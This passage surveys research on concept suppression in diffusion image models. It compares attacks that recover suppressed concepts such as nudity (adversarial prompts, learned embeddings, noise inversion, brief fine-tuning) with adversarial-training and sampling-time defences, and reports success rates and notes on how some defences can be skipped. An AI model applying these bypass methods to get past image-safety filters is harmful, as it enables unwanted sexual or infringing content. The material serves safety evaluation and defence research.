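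Adversarial prompts against suppression transfer less well between model versions. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang and colleagues took prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk had found for ESD and tested them on Forget-Me-Not models built from different versions of Stable Diffusion. The success rate was 81.69% on version 1.4, 39.44% on version 2.0 and 49.30% on version 2.1. Both later versions were also trained on filtered data, so the lower rates do not necessarily mean that suppression works better there. Filtering alone did not make version 2.1 safe, since it produced only 2.16% fewer unsafe pictures than version 1.4 in Chen and colleagues' tests with ordinary prompts.

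Searching for new adversarial prompts on a newer model tests it better than reusing old ones. In *Concept Score Relearning*, UnlearnDiffAtk more than doubled the success rate against the suppression method EraseAnything on FLUX.1-dev, so a newer architecture does not by itself prevent this kind of attack. Against ESD, another suppression method, UnlearnDiffAtk had no successes on FLUX.1-dev while P4D had some, although the two attacks' success rates against ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were less than two percentage points apart. An attack's results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may therefore be a poor predictor of its results on FLUX.

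## Whether a suppressed concept is removed or only harder to reach

An attack on a model with a suppressed concept can fail because the model can no longer depict the concept, or because the attack missed an input that still works. According to Pham and colleagues, ESD's developers presented it as a way "to permanently remove" concepts from a model's weights. Pham and colleagues dispute that ESD or any of the six other methods they tested does this.

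### The input-filtering argument

Their argument has four steps:

1. When a prompt names the suppressed concept, the suppressed model usually fails to depict it.
2. When a learned embedding replaces the name, the same model depicts the concept, although nobody has changed its weights.
3. An embedding can only bring out what the weights are already able to produce.
4. The weights therefore still contain the concept, and suppression has only changed which inputs lead to it.

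Pham and colleagues conclude that suppression is probably a form of input filtering. Developers train and test it on the concept's name and similar prompts, and it protects much less against other inputs.

The first step is true only on average. With the name in the prompt, Selective Amnesia still produced recognisable churches 56.2% of the time, and negative prompts still produced French horns 62.4% of the time. These exceptions do not weaken the conclusion, because a model that draws a church on request has not lost the concept. Negative prompts and SLD leave the original weights unchanged, so the conclusion holds for them without any experiment. The argument matters for the five methods that change the weights, where learned embeddings recovered much of the lost accuracy.

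If the argument is right, internal mechanisms and external filters differ less than they seemed to. ESD builds its restriction into the model's weights, which makes it harder to delete than a prompt filter, but an attacker can leave it in place and look for an input it does not cover, much as they would with a filter.

ESD is only partly like a filter. It also made the model worse at drawing objects it was not meant to erase, so its training evidently changes more than the model's response to a few words.

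### Whether the embedding supplies the concept

The third step is the most doubtful. Textual Inversion is designed to make a model draw things it has no word for. Perhaps an embedding could also make a model draw a church after the concept has been removed, by combining towers, arched windows and crosses. Its success would then be little evidence that the model had kept the concept.

Pham and colleagues' controls are evidence against the idea that Textual Inversion simply teaches the model the erased concept again. Textual Inversion did much worse with film characters that were rare in the training data, and it reproduced the digit 0 less well on a small model trained without zeros than on one trained with all ten digits.

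The digit test is cleaner because the researchers knew exactly what each model was trained on. However, both controls consist of sample pictures without success rates, and "worse" could still mean partly successful. They also provide little evidence about concepts that a model could assemble from familiar parts, as it might with a church.

The object results are some further evidence that the example pictures cannot supply a concept by themselves. A classifier recognised only 6.4% of the original model's pictures of cassette players. If the examples were enough, embeddings learned from 30 of them should have scored well above that, but they scored between 2.4% and 9.4% across the seven methods. An embedding can do somewhat better than the object's name. With SLD's medium setting, for example, the score for chain saws was 86.6%, compared with 68.6% for the original model. But embeddings did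 not help with cassette players, which the original model drew badly.

Pham and colleagues also tested embeddings that they had learned on models with Van Gogh's style suppressed in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model produced the style too, which they take as evidence that suppression merely remaps a concept to new embeddings. "Remaps" is slightly misleading, because embeddings that work in the original model must have produced the style before suppression, and the training simply failed to block them.

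This also explains why the embeddings that Chin and colleagues learned on the original model rarely worked on ESD. Suppression blocks some of the original's routes to a concept, so a route that works in the suppressed model will usually work in the original, but not the reverse. The transfer is weak evidence on whether an embedding can supply its own concept, because the two models are near copies and a description of Van Gogh's style put together from brushstrokes and colours would probably work in both.

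### Avoidance and removal

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) begin by pointing out that a suppressed model's picture alone cannot show whether the model has lost a concept or only stopped responding to its name. Developers take dogs to be gone when a prompt for a dog produces a coherent picture of something else, but a model also tends to produce a coherent picture from a random string of letters.

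Lu and colleagues, a group that includes developers of both ESD and Concept Inversion, propose two models of what suppression might do:

- **Guidance-based avoidance** changes how the prompt steers generation, so that the concept's name leads somewhere else. The model can still make pictures of the concept if something other than the name leads it there.
- **Destruction-based removal** makes pictures of the concept improbable whatever the input. The name may still steer the model towards the concept, but it ends up with the nearest thing it can still draw.

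The final version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (NeurIPS 2025) describes removal as lowering the concept's "unconditional likelihood", its probability without any prompt.

Suppose the true noise at one position in a noisy picture of a church is 0.8. A model that has only learned to avoid the concept might predict −0.4 when the prompt contains "church" but still predict 0.8 with some other embedding. If the concept were completely removed, no input would give accurate predictions across the whole picture.

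Lu and colleagues tested UCE, the two variants of ESD and four other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss, so that the model gets worse at predicting noise in pictures of the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to be better at the concept, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction. If that training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, the method would lower the original weight from 0.50 to 0.48 or further. RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that bring the concept back and edits them away, and STEREO also uses adversarial prompts in its training.

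Besides UnlearnDiffAtk and Textual Inversion, they used several probes that do not search for text:

- In the completion probe, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the suppressed model does the rest.
- In the inpainting probe, the suppressed model fills in a blank square in the middle of a picture of the concept.
- In the noise probe, a program adds extra noise after each denoising step, which lets the process wander further from its usual path. It makes 24 pictures per prompt and keeps the one that CLIP rates closest to the concept.

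The final version of the study adds a probe in which a classifier steers the generation.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the suppressed object, in percent, and its accuracy on concepts that nobody had suppressed.

| Method | Name | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
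| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look about equally good when the prompt is the concept's name, with scores below 5%. With learned embeddings, their scores range from 0.6% to 71.2%. UCE and both variants of ESD fail every probe to a considerable degree, as one would expect if the concept were only harder to reach. Gradient ascent does well on every probe and comes closest to removing the concept.

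Two methods fit neither description well. RECE let the concept through only 7.2% of the time with UnlearnDiffAtk's typable prompts but 58.2% with learned embeddings, so it mostly protects against text. STEREO resisted both kinds of input, but the concept got through 21.2% of the time when the original model ran the first ten denoising steps and 3.2% when it ran only the first five. The result therefore also depends on how much of the picture exists when the suppressed model takes over.

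The classifier is unlikely to be recognising the concept from the partly finished picture alone, because the gradient ascent model received the same kind of input and scored only 3.2%. The inpainting results are harder to interpret because the classifier scored the whole picture, and the blank square covers only about a fifth of it. Even the gradient ascent model therefore scored 61.7%, compared with 77.7% for the original model. Inside the square, ESD-u's filling had a lower CLIP similarity to the concept than gradient ascent's, which is the opposite of what the division into avoidance and removal predicts. The samples are more informative. Task Vector's model filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, although learned embeddings had rarely recovered its suppressed concepts.

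Lu and colleagues also tracked what appeared in place of the concept as they strengthened the suppression. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent replacement, while ESD produced varied images. This fits the two models but is not enough to distinguish between them. Ablating Concepts, for example, would probably produce a consistent replacement because the developer chose one.

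The methods that come closest to removing a concept also most impair the model's ability to draw other concepts. Accuracy on other concepts was 52.2% for gradient ascent and 52.8% for STEREO, compared with 75.0% for UCE. Some of the apparent removal may therefore be general damage, since a model that could draw nothing would pass every probe. General damage cannot explain all of it, because after gradient ascent the model still drew about half of the other concepts recognisably but almost none of the suppressed ones.

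Even the low scores do not prove that a concept is gone. The noise probe sometimes recovered churches from gradient ascent and STEREO models when UnlearnDiffAtk and Textual Inversion had both failed with the same prompt and seed. Each probe can therefore find traces that the others miss, although Textual Inversion found the most overall.

### Recovering a picture from noise alone

*TINA* attacks without text. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the picture, and a program can in principle run the steps backwards from a picture to its starting noise. *TINA* does this on a model with a suppressed concept, using a picture of that concept and an empty prompt. The attack counts as a success if the same model regenerates the picture from the resulting noise.

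Each backward step has to find a noisier latent $z_t$ from the cleaner one, $z_{t-1}$. The difficulty is that the calculation needs the model's noise prediction for $z_t$, which the program does not have yet. Ordinary inversion uses the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead, and the small errors add up over the steps. *TINA* corrects each step by minimising

$$\left\|C_1(t)\,z_{t-1} + C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - z_t\right\|_2^2$$

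where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are fixed numbers from the noise schedule. When this quantity is zero, the forward step leads from $z_t$ exactly back to $z_{t-1}$.

The paper tests twelve suppression methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table compares some of its success rates, in percent, with those of two attacks that use text or embeddings.

| Concept | Suppression | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | TINA |
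|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 76.05 | 74.65 | 82.39 |
| Nudity | AdvUnlearn | 23.24 | 76.76 | 78.87 |
| Nudity | STEREO | 25.35 | 16.90 | 80.99 |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 32.0 | 8.0 | 70.0 |
| Van Gogh's style | STEREO | 0.0 | 4.0 | 44.0 |
| Tench | ESD | 46.0 | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Tench | STEREO | 2.0 | 2.0 | 72.0 |

Concept Inversion scored low on Van Gogh's style at least partly because the learned embeddings mostly produced portraits of Van Gogh himself instead of pictures in his style.

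*TINA* concludes that existing methods cut the link between text and picture but leave the visual knowledge in place. The objection to learned embeddings applies much more strongly to starting noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an embedding for one token has 768 numbers, while the starting noise for a standard picture has 16,384, as many as the finished latent. The noise could therefore carry most of the picture. People use the same kind of inversion to edit their own photographs, which can show things the model never saw in training.

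The obvious control is a model that never learned the concept, and *TINA* came close to having one. To test a newer architecture, it used a version of PixArt that cannot draw a tench, so it switched to parachutes. If *TINA* had also regenerated tench pictures on that model, its success on suppressed models would be weak evidence that they had kept the concept.

Some of the paper's results suggest that the noise does not contain all the information about the target picture. After STEREO suppressed Van Gogh's style, many regenerated pictures kept the target's layout but lost its brushwork and colours. Other results fit both explanations. For the tench, success stayed between 68% and 78% across five very different suppression methods. This could mean that all five left the concept intact, or that the method hardly matters when the noise already contains the picture's information.

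*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) uses a stricter criterion for a similar test. The regenerated picture must be of high quality, and the starting noise must be likely, meaning typical of the random noise from which the model normally starts. Even by this criterion, the paper finds that many methods had not erased their concepts. But a likely starting noise may still carry information about its picture, so the comparison with an unlearned concept would be useful here too.

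*TINA* has little practical use as an attack, because the attacker must already have the forbidden picture and gets back a copy of it.

### Retraining the suppressed model

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, let the attacker change the model's weights. They used ESD and UCE to suppress ten kinds of object and five artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then briefly trained the suppressed models in two ways. One was DreamBooth, a personalisation technique that teaches a model to associate a rare word with a few example pictures. The other reversed ESD's training so that it strengthened the concept. The table gives a classifier's average accuracy on the ten objects, in percent.

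| | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.88 | 74.88 |
| After suppression | 0.48 | 11.24 |
| After DreamBooth | 46.98 | 58.25 |
| After reversed ESD training | 76.68 | 48.80 |

Reversed training brought the ESD models back to the level of the original model. It took only about six minutes for one object on a single consumer graphics card, compared with about four for DreamBooth.

Liu and Zhang infer that the suppressed models had kept their internal representations of the concepts. The experiments show that suppression is easy to reverse, but not why. DreamBooth is designed to teach models things they have not seen, such as a particular person's dog, so it might have worked even if the concepts had been removed. For artists' styles, it raised the average CLIP similarity on ESD models from 0.093 to 0.666, about three times the original model's 0.219, so it must have done more than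 restore what the original model could do.

Reversed training has a different problem. Its target adds the change that the concept's name makes to a noise prediction, and the published formula seems to take this change from the original model. The running example supports this reading. In the original model, the name raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.8, a change of +0.6. In a model suppressed with ESD, the name lowers the prediction from 0.2 to −0.4, a change of −0.6, so adding the suppressed model's own change would push the picture further from the concept. If the change did come from the original model, reversed training put the concept back into the suppressed model, and the recovery is poor evidence that the suppressed model had kept it.

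Liu and Zhang also offer a formal criterion, under which a concept is not genuinely removed if a small change to the weights, together with some change to the prompt, gives the model a nonzero probability of generating pictures of it. The criterion does not specify how small the weight change must be, so a model that had never learned the concept could also fail if a few minutes of training were enough to teach it.

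Many people want image models that they can easily personalise with a few pictures of their own, but the tools for doing this can also bring back a concept that a developer has suppressed. This conflict exists whether the concept was removed or only made harder to reach.

### Four standards for a claim of removal

These experiments test different claims, which form a scale from weak to strong:

- **Resistance to ordinary prompts:** the concept does not appear when people ask for it by name or in similar words.
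- **Resistance to any typable prompt:** no sequence of real tokens brings the concept back.
- **Resistance to any input:** free embeddings, chosen starting noise and partly finished pictures also fail.
- **Resistance to later fine-tuning:** the concept stays absent even after someone trains the model further.

A method can meet the weakest standard but fail the strongest. Liu and Zhang's ESD models produced the suppressed object 0.48% of the time when the prompt named it, but 76.68% of the time after a few minutes of training. A method can also fail an intermediate standard. In *TINA*'s tests of AdvUnlearn on nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 23.24% of prompts, while a learned embedding succeeded on 76.76% of the same prompts.

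Resistance to ordinary prompts is the only standard that is easy to test directly, by sampling prompts that users write. The stronger standards require that no input, or no kind of training, can bring the concept back, and no search can cover every possibility. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ ways to put five tokens in front of a prompt. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a model meets one of these standards, although one successful attack is enough to show that it doesn't.

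The standard a developer has to meet depends on the claim and on how people will use the model. Resistance to ordinary prompts is enough to prevent accidental nudity in a hosted service. If some users try to get around the safeguards, the service also has to resist adversarial prompts that they can type, and adversarial pictures if it accepts uploads. It doesn't have to resist free embeddings if outsiders can't enter them. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can use free embeddings or fine-tune the model, so a claim that the released model cannot produce the concept has to meet the strongest standard.

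*TRACE* (2025), a paper on another suppression method, defines complete erasure as leaving "no distinguishable representation" of the concept inside the model at any point in the generation process. This definition is harder to check than any of the four standards, because a model might represent a concept in a form that researchers do not recognise.

It may be impossible for any useful model to keep a concept suppressed against every input and after any fine-tuning. A chosen starting noise might make a model produce a picture of something it never learned, and fine-tuning on a few example pictures can teach it something new. A fairer test is to compare the suppressed model with one trained without the concept. This matches the usual aim of machine unlearning, which Pham and colleagues describe as making a model behave as though it had never seen certain training data. If the suppressed model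 recovers the concept no more easily than the other model learns it, the concept is gone for all practical purposes.

For Stable Diffusion, this comparison would require training a second large model from scratch, which is expensive. Pham and colleagues' experiment with digits shows that the comparison is feasible on a small scale, but they did not include a model that had learned the digit 0 and then had it suppressed.

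## Training suppression to withstand adversarial prompts

Developers can search for attacks themselves while training a model to suppress a concept. This method, adversarial training, comes from image classification, where a program creates inputs that fool a classifier and then trains the classifier on them. For concept suppression, a program searches for an input that makes the model generate the concept again, adjusts the model to suppress the concept for that input too, and repeats the process.

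### A search inside the training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, present a method of this kind called AdvUnlearn. They write it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_{\text{u}}(\theta, c_{\text{adv}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{c'}\;\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c')$$

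The inner problem, on the right, keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for the input $c_{\text{adv}}$ that best restores the concept. Its loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$, the same as P4D's, compares the suppressed model's noise prediction with the original model's. The outer problem then adjusts the weights using ESD's training target, applied to $c_{\text{adv}}$ instead of the concept's name alone.

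In the running example, ESD lowered the prediction for the concept's name from 0.8 to −0.4. Suppose the inner search finds a prefix that raises it to 0.7. If the original model also predicts 0.7 for the prefixed name, ESD's target for the prefixed name is $0.2 - (0.7 - 0.2) = -0.3$, and the outer update moves the prediction towards that value. The next search runs on the updated weights from a new random starting point.

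AdvUnlearn makes 1,000 outer updates, each after a 30-step inner search. The search adjusts a free vector placed in front of the concept's name, so the training inputs include some that no typed prompt could produce. A faster version takes one step per search, which cuts the time per update from 78.57 to 12.13 seconds. When the suppressed concept was nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 28.87% of prompts against the faster version and 21.13% against the full one.

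### Protecting ordinary pictures and moving to the text encoder

The first attempt, which simply added the search to ESD, made the model much worse at drawing in general. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the outer loss:

$$\ell_{\text{u}}(\theta, c_{\text{adv}}) = \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c_{\text{adv}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tilde{c}, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \tilde{c}, t)\|_2^2\right]$$

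Here $\tilde{c}$ is an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of" some everyday object, and the term penalises any difference between the new model's prediction and the original's. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects. The prompts come from a list of 243, from which a language model has removed anything related to the suppressed concept. Each update uses five of them.

The table shows the main steps in developing attack-resistant suppression of nudity. The attack is UnlearnDiffAtk, and FID measures image quality (lower is better).

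| Training | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial search | Denoising network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoising network | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

When AdvUnlearn trained the denoising network, protecting image quality removed most of the added robustness, and the final attack success rate was only about 8 percentage points below that of plain ESD. Training the text encoder gave a much better balance between robustness and quality. Zhang and colleagues chose the encoder because it has fewer weights and so trains faster, earlier work had found that it controls the picture's content, and other image models can use the same retrained encoder.

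The table does not separate the effect of the search from the effect of changing the encoder. Plain ESD on the text encoder resisted the attack better than AdvUnlearn, but it ruined the pictures. Training the encoder with the ordinary prompts but without the search would show how much the search contributes.

For styles and objects, AdvUnlearn improved on ESD in both robustness and quality. The original model's CLIP score is 0.311.

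| Suppressed concept | Attack success, ESD | Attack success, AdvUnlearn | FID, ESD | FID, AdvUnlearn | CLIP score, ESD | CLIP score, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% | 21.13% | 18.18 | 19.34 | 0.302 | 0.290 |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 18.71 | 16.96 | 0.304 | 0.308 |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 20.95 | 18.06 | 0.300 | 0.305 |

Retraining the encoder's first layer was enough to suppress a style or an object, but nudity was harder, and each additional retrained layer made its suppression more robust.

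The retrained encoder also works in other models without further training. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 it lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 95.74% to 16.20%. It helped less in DreamShaper, a customised model, where the rate fell from 90.14% to 61.27%.

### Fewer and better-chosen inputs

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that earlier adversarial training relied on poor attacks. The inner search should average its error over many noise samples and denoising steps, but doing so at every search step takes too long. AdvUnlearn therefore draws one new sample per search step, and R.A.C.E., a similar method, uses a single sample for the whole search. The resulting inputs may fit the samples used without representing the concept well.

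To check this, Yin and colleagues generated pictures with three partly suppressed models, using the inputs that each kind of search found. The pictures' average CLIP similarity to the suppressed concept was 26.22 with 100 samples per search, 24.97 with ten and 23.79 with one.

Their own method, S-GRACE, keeps the single sample but adds a term that rewards inputs whose meaning is close to the concept's name:

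$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{adv}}, t)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\bigl(1 - \text{sim}(\mathcal{T}(c_{\text{name}}),\, \mathcal{T}(c_{\text{adv}}))\bigr)$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the original text encoder and "sim" is cosine similarity. The extra term raised the average rating from 23.79 to 24.73, still slightly below that of the ten-sample search that represents AdvUnlearn. Better inputs alone therefore do not explain why S-GRACE was more robust than AdvUnlearn. The term is still essential to S-GRACE, since UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 12.68% to 73.94% without it.

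The outer step works entirely on text vectors. It moves the new encoder's output for each adversarial input away from the concept's original vector, but keeps it fairly close to that input's own original vector, so the replacement is something related. It also keeps the vectors for 16 other terms in place. Because none of this uses the denoising network, the whole procedure takes about four minutes.

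The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. "Learned embedding" refers to the Concept Inversion attack. STEREO is an older method that trains on embeddings from the same attack.

| Method | Adversarial inputs in training | Training time | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 | 40 min | 75.00 | 26.06 | 80.00 | – |
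| R.A.C.E. | 1,000 | 72 min | 49.00 | 19.72 | 47.00 | 71.13 |
| AdvUnlearn | 800 | 1,170 min | 19.72 | 16.90 | 21.13 | 57.75 |
| STEREO | – | 40 min | 29.58 | 7.75 | 30.99 | 5.63 |
| S-GRACE | 32 | 4 min | 14.79 | 5.63 | 12.68 | 59.86 |

S-GRACE did best against all three attacks that produce typable text. It also reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to 4% or less for two painting styles and four kinds of object, but the rate was 37.62% for violence and 73.47% for illegal activity. Yin and colleagues found that the inputs from their own search represented these two concepts poorly, so the outer step had little useful training data. A broad category such as illegal activity has no single appearance for a search to target.

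### Training without any attack

In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) also retrain only the text encoder, but they do not search for adversarial prompts. They object that AdvUnlearn's search requires a lot of computation and lowers picture quality, and that most suppression methods depend on parts found only in older models. They treat suppression as the problem of making two groups of prompts indistinguishable.

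A language model wrote 50 prompts for nude subjects and, for each of them, five harmless prompts with a similar setting and subject. During training, a small classifier predicts which group a prompt came from, based on the encoder's vector for each token. The encoder learns to make the vectors from the nude prompts resemble those from the harmless ones. Another loss term keeps the harmless prompts' vectors close to their original values. Training on the 250 pairs takes about five seconds.

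A mathematical bound motivates this design. Let $R_{\text{c}}$ be the share of pictures that show the concept when prompts ask for it, and $R_{\text{h}}$ the same share for harmless prompts. Then

$$R_{\text{c}} \le R_{\text{h}} + \sup_{\eta}\,\bigl|\Pr_{\text{c}}[\eta = 1] - \Pr_{\text{h}}[\eta = 1]\bigr|$$

where $\eta$ is any classifier that sees only the text vectors. If harmless prompts lead to the concept 1% of the time, and the best classifier answers "concept" for 60% of the concept prompts and 50% of the harmless ones, then at most 11% of pictures from concept prompts can show the concept. The denoising network sees the same vectors as the classifier, so it can't respond to a difference that no classifier can detect.

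The bound applies to averages over a population of prompts. An attacker looks for individual prompts, which may be too rare in that population to affect the average much, or may lie outside it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether TEA resists adversarial prompts.

Farashah and colleagues tested ready-made lists of adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA and AdvUnlearn reduced the average success rate about equally, from 92.58% to 1.14% and 1.38% respectively. TEA did better on quality, with a CLIP score of 30.72 against 29.17 for AdvUnlearn and 31.45 for the original model. TEA also had the lowest success rates when three attacks searched for prompts directly against each suppressed model. When ten celebrities were suppressed, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 4% of 50 attempts against TEA, compared with 6% against AdvUnlearn and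 92% against ESD.

Blocking only the concept's own words is not enough, because a text encoder mixes information between positions, so later words in a prompt also carry traces of the concept. In an additional experiment, the attack success rate on the MMA-Diffusion list was 28.30% when TEA aligned only the vectors at the concept words' positions, compared with 1.20% when it aligned every position.

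TEA is one of the few methods with results on newer architectures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average success rate over the three lists fell from 42.79% to 7.49%. Farashah and colleagues then moved two of the retrained encoders into FLUX.1-dev, where the average fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. Some of the remaining successes on FLUX were pictures of clothed people that NudeNet had flagged for bare shoulders or midriffs. With a second detector, the success rate on the Ring-A-Bell list was 16.46% instead of 48.10%.

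### Defences that act during sampling

Semantic Surgery leaves all the weights alone and edits the text vectors of each prompt just before generation. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, start from the observation that differences between text vectors can represent meanings, so that subtracting the right vector should remove a concept from a prompt. If $e$ is the encoder's output for the prompt, the edited version is

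$$e' = e - \hat{\rho}\,(e_{\text{concept}} - e_{\text{empty}}), \qquad \hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-(a - \beta)/0.02\bigr)}$$

where $e_{\text{empty}}$ is the output for an empty prompt and $a$ is the cosine similarity between $e$ and the vector in brackets. The number $\hat{\rho}$ estimates how strongly the prompt contains the concept, and $\beta$ is a threshold set for each task. If $\beta$ were 0.10, a prompt with a similarity of 0.14 would get $\hat{\rho} = 0.88$ and lose most of the concept's vector. A prompt at 0.06 would get 0.12. The method makes no change when $\hat{\rho}$ is below 0.5.

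Sometimes the rest of the prompt brings the concept back, as when mentioning a road leads the model to draw trees. An optional second stage therefore checks the finished picture with a detector and, if the concept is there, generates the picture again with a correction that covers what the detector found. With this stage, NudeNet found a total of one exposed body part in the pictures from all 4,703 I2P prompts, compared with 751 for the original model. Without the second stage, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 1.05% of 380 prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on none.

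These defences save training time but add computation to each picture. The subtraction takes little computation, but generating a picture a second time, when a picture needs it, roughly doubles the time. Xiong and colleagues report that the average time on safety benchmarks is comparable to that of other training-free methods. Two such methods, SLD and SAFREE, take about 1.5 times as long per picture as the original model, according to Farashah and colleagues, whereas a retrained encoder adds no time.

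If a picture normally takes four seconds to generate, SLD adds two seconds to each one. AdvUnlearn's training takes about 15 hours, according to Farashah and colleagues, so it would save time over SLD only after about 27,000 pictures. TEA takes five seconds and would save time after three pictures.

*Disciplined Diffusion* runs its detector on every prompt but its editor only on prompts that look harmful, so a provider with mostly harmless traffic would run the editor only occasionally.

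Anyone with the weights can skip Semantic Surgery by sending the encoder's output straight to the denoising network. The detector and editor of *Disciplined Diffusion* also work alongside the model, so they can presumably be skipped as easily. Both defences suit a hosted service, where users cannot change the software. AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE and TEA are only slightly harder to remove from an open model, because doing so means replacing one file. The version of AdvUnlearn that trains the denoising network would be harder to undo, but it was only slightly more robust than ESD.

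### The price in quality and in neighbouring concepts

Three papers found similar losses of quality from AdvUnlearn's suppression of nudity. The original model's CLIP score is about 31, and AdvUnlearn's was lower by 2.1 points in its developers' tests, 2.0 in those of Yin and colleagues, and 2.3 in those of Farashah and colleagues. FID is a less dependable sign of damage, since one variant of S-GRACE had a better FID than the original model (11.98 compared with 14.05) even though its images matched their prompts slightly less well.

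In extreme cases, a model can resist adversarial prompts because its ability to generate images is badly damaged. When Yin and colleagues removed the term that protects other concepts, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell to zero, but the CLIP score dropped to 16.70 and FID rose to 87.27. An attack success rate is therefore of little use for judging a defence without a measure of quality.

These quality scores come from thousands of captions about everyday scenes, so they can hide a severe loss in a narrow area. Harmless concepts that often appear with the suppressed one are most at risk, such as people when the suppressed concept is nudity. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) is about these harmless concepts, which a model should still be able to draw after suppression. Adversarial training seems likely to put them at greater risk than ordinary suppression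 does, because it searches beyond the suppressed concept's name and may reach inputs that also represent them.

The three methods protect neighbouring concepts differently. AdvUnlearn's list of ordinary prompts excludes any that a language model classifies as related to the suppressed concept, though these may be the ones that most need protection. S-GRACE uses a language model to generate terms that often occur with the concept but are otherwise unrelated to it, and preserves those. TEA uses harmless prompts with the same setting and subject as the prompts it suppresses.

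A model with a celebrity suppressed should draw some other person instead, but it also passes the test if it draws nobody. With one celebrity suppressed, AdvUnlearn produced a detectable face in only 70.8% of the pictures requested of that person, while TEA did so in at least 96.8% with one, five or ten suppressed. TEA still had some effect on other celebrities. A detector recognised 89.7% of them after TEA had suppressed one person and 82.6% after ten.

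The choice of protected terms also affects robustness. When Yin and colleagues had a smaller language model choose them, the CLIP score hardly changed, but UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 12.68% to 23.94%.

Sampling-time defences have a milder form of the same problem. Semantic Surgery is meant to leave a prompt unchanged if it does not contain the suppressed concept. Its FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions were identical to the original model's when it suppressed 100 artists' styles, but its CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 30.75 when it suppressed nudity, so it must have changed some ordinary pictures too.

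Its tests on ten kinds of object also suggest that suppressing one kind can impair similar kinds. After it suppressed cars, a detector's average success on the other nine kinds fell from 87.56% to 79.78%, while suppressing aeroplanes had no effect on the average. Much of the fall after suppressing cars may come from trucks, the kind most like them.

### Whether training removes the weakness

AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE and TEA do not change the denoising network, so they cannot remove a concept from the whole model. If the network received the vectors that the original encoder produces for the concept's name, it would generate the same picture as before. Training can only change which inputs lead to such vectors. It could cover inputs one by one, or change the encoder's response to the concept so broadly that new inputs also fail.

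**Attacks like the one used in training.** AdvUnlearn's developers count UnlearnDiffAtk as an unseen attack because its objective differs from the one in their inner search, which comes from P4D. But Yin and colleagues treat P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk as nearly the same procedure, and the results support them. Against AdvUnlearn, P4D succeeded on 19.72% of 142 prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 21.13%, a difference of two prompts. Both rates are far below ESD's, so adversarial training works against the kind of search used in training, though about a fifth of the prompts still succeed.

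**Unseen attacks that produce text.** TEA's results are good evidence that robustness can extend beyond a list of known attacks. TEA trained on plain descriptions and no adversarial prompts, yet almost none of the prompts in three published lists of attacks succeeded against it. The number of training inputs also seems to matter less than their quality, since S-GRACE did better with 32 than R.A.C.E. did with 1,000. Doubling the number of inputs that S-GRACE finds in each round lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by only one prompt, from 12.68% to 11.97%, and made ordinary pictures slightly worse.

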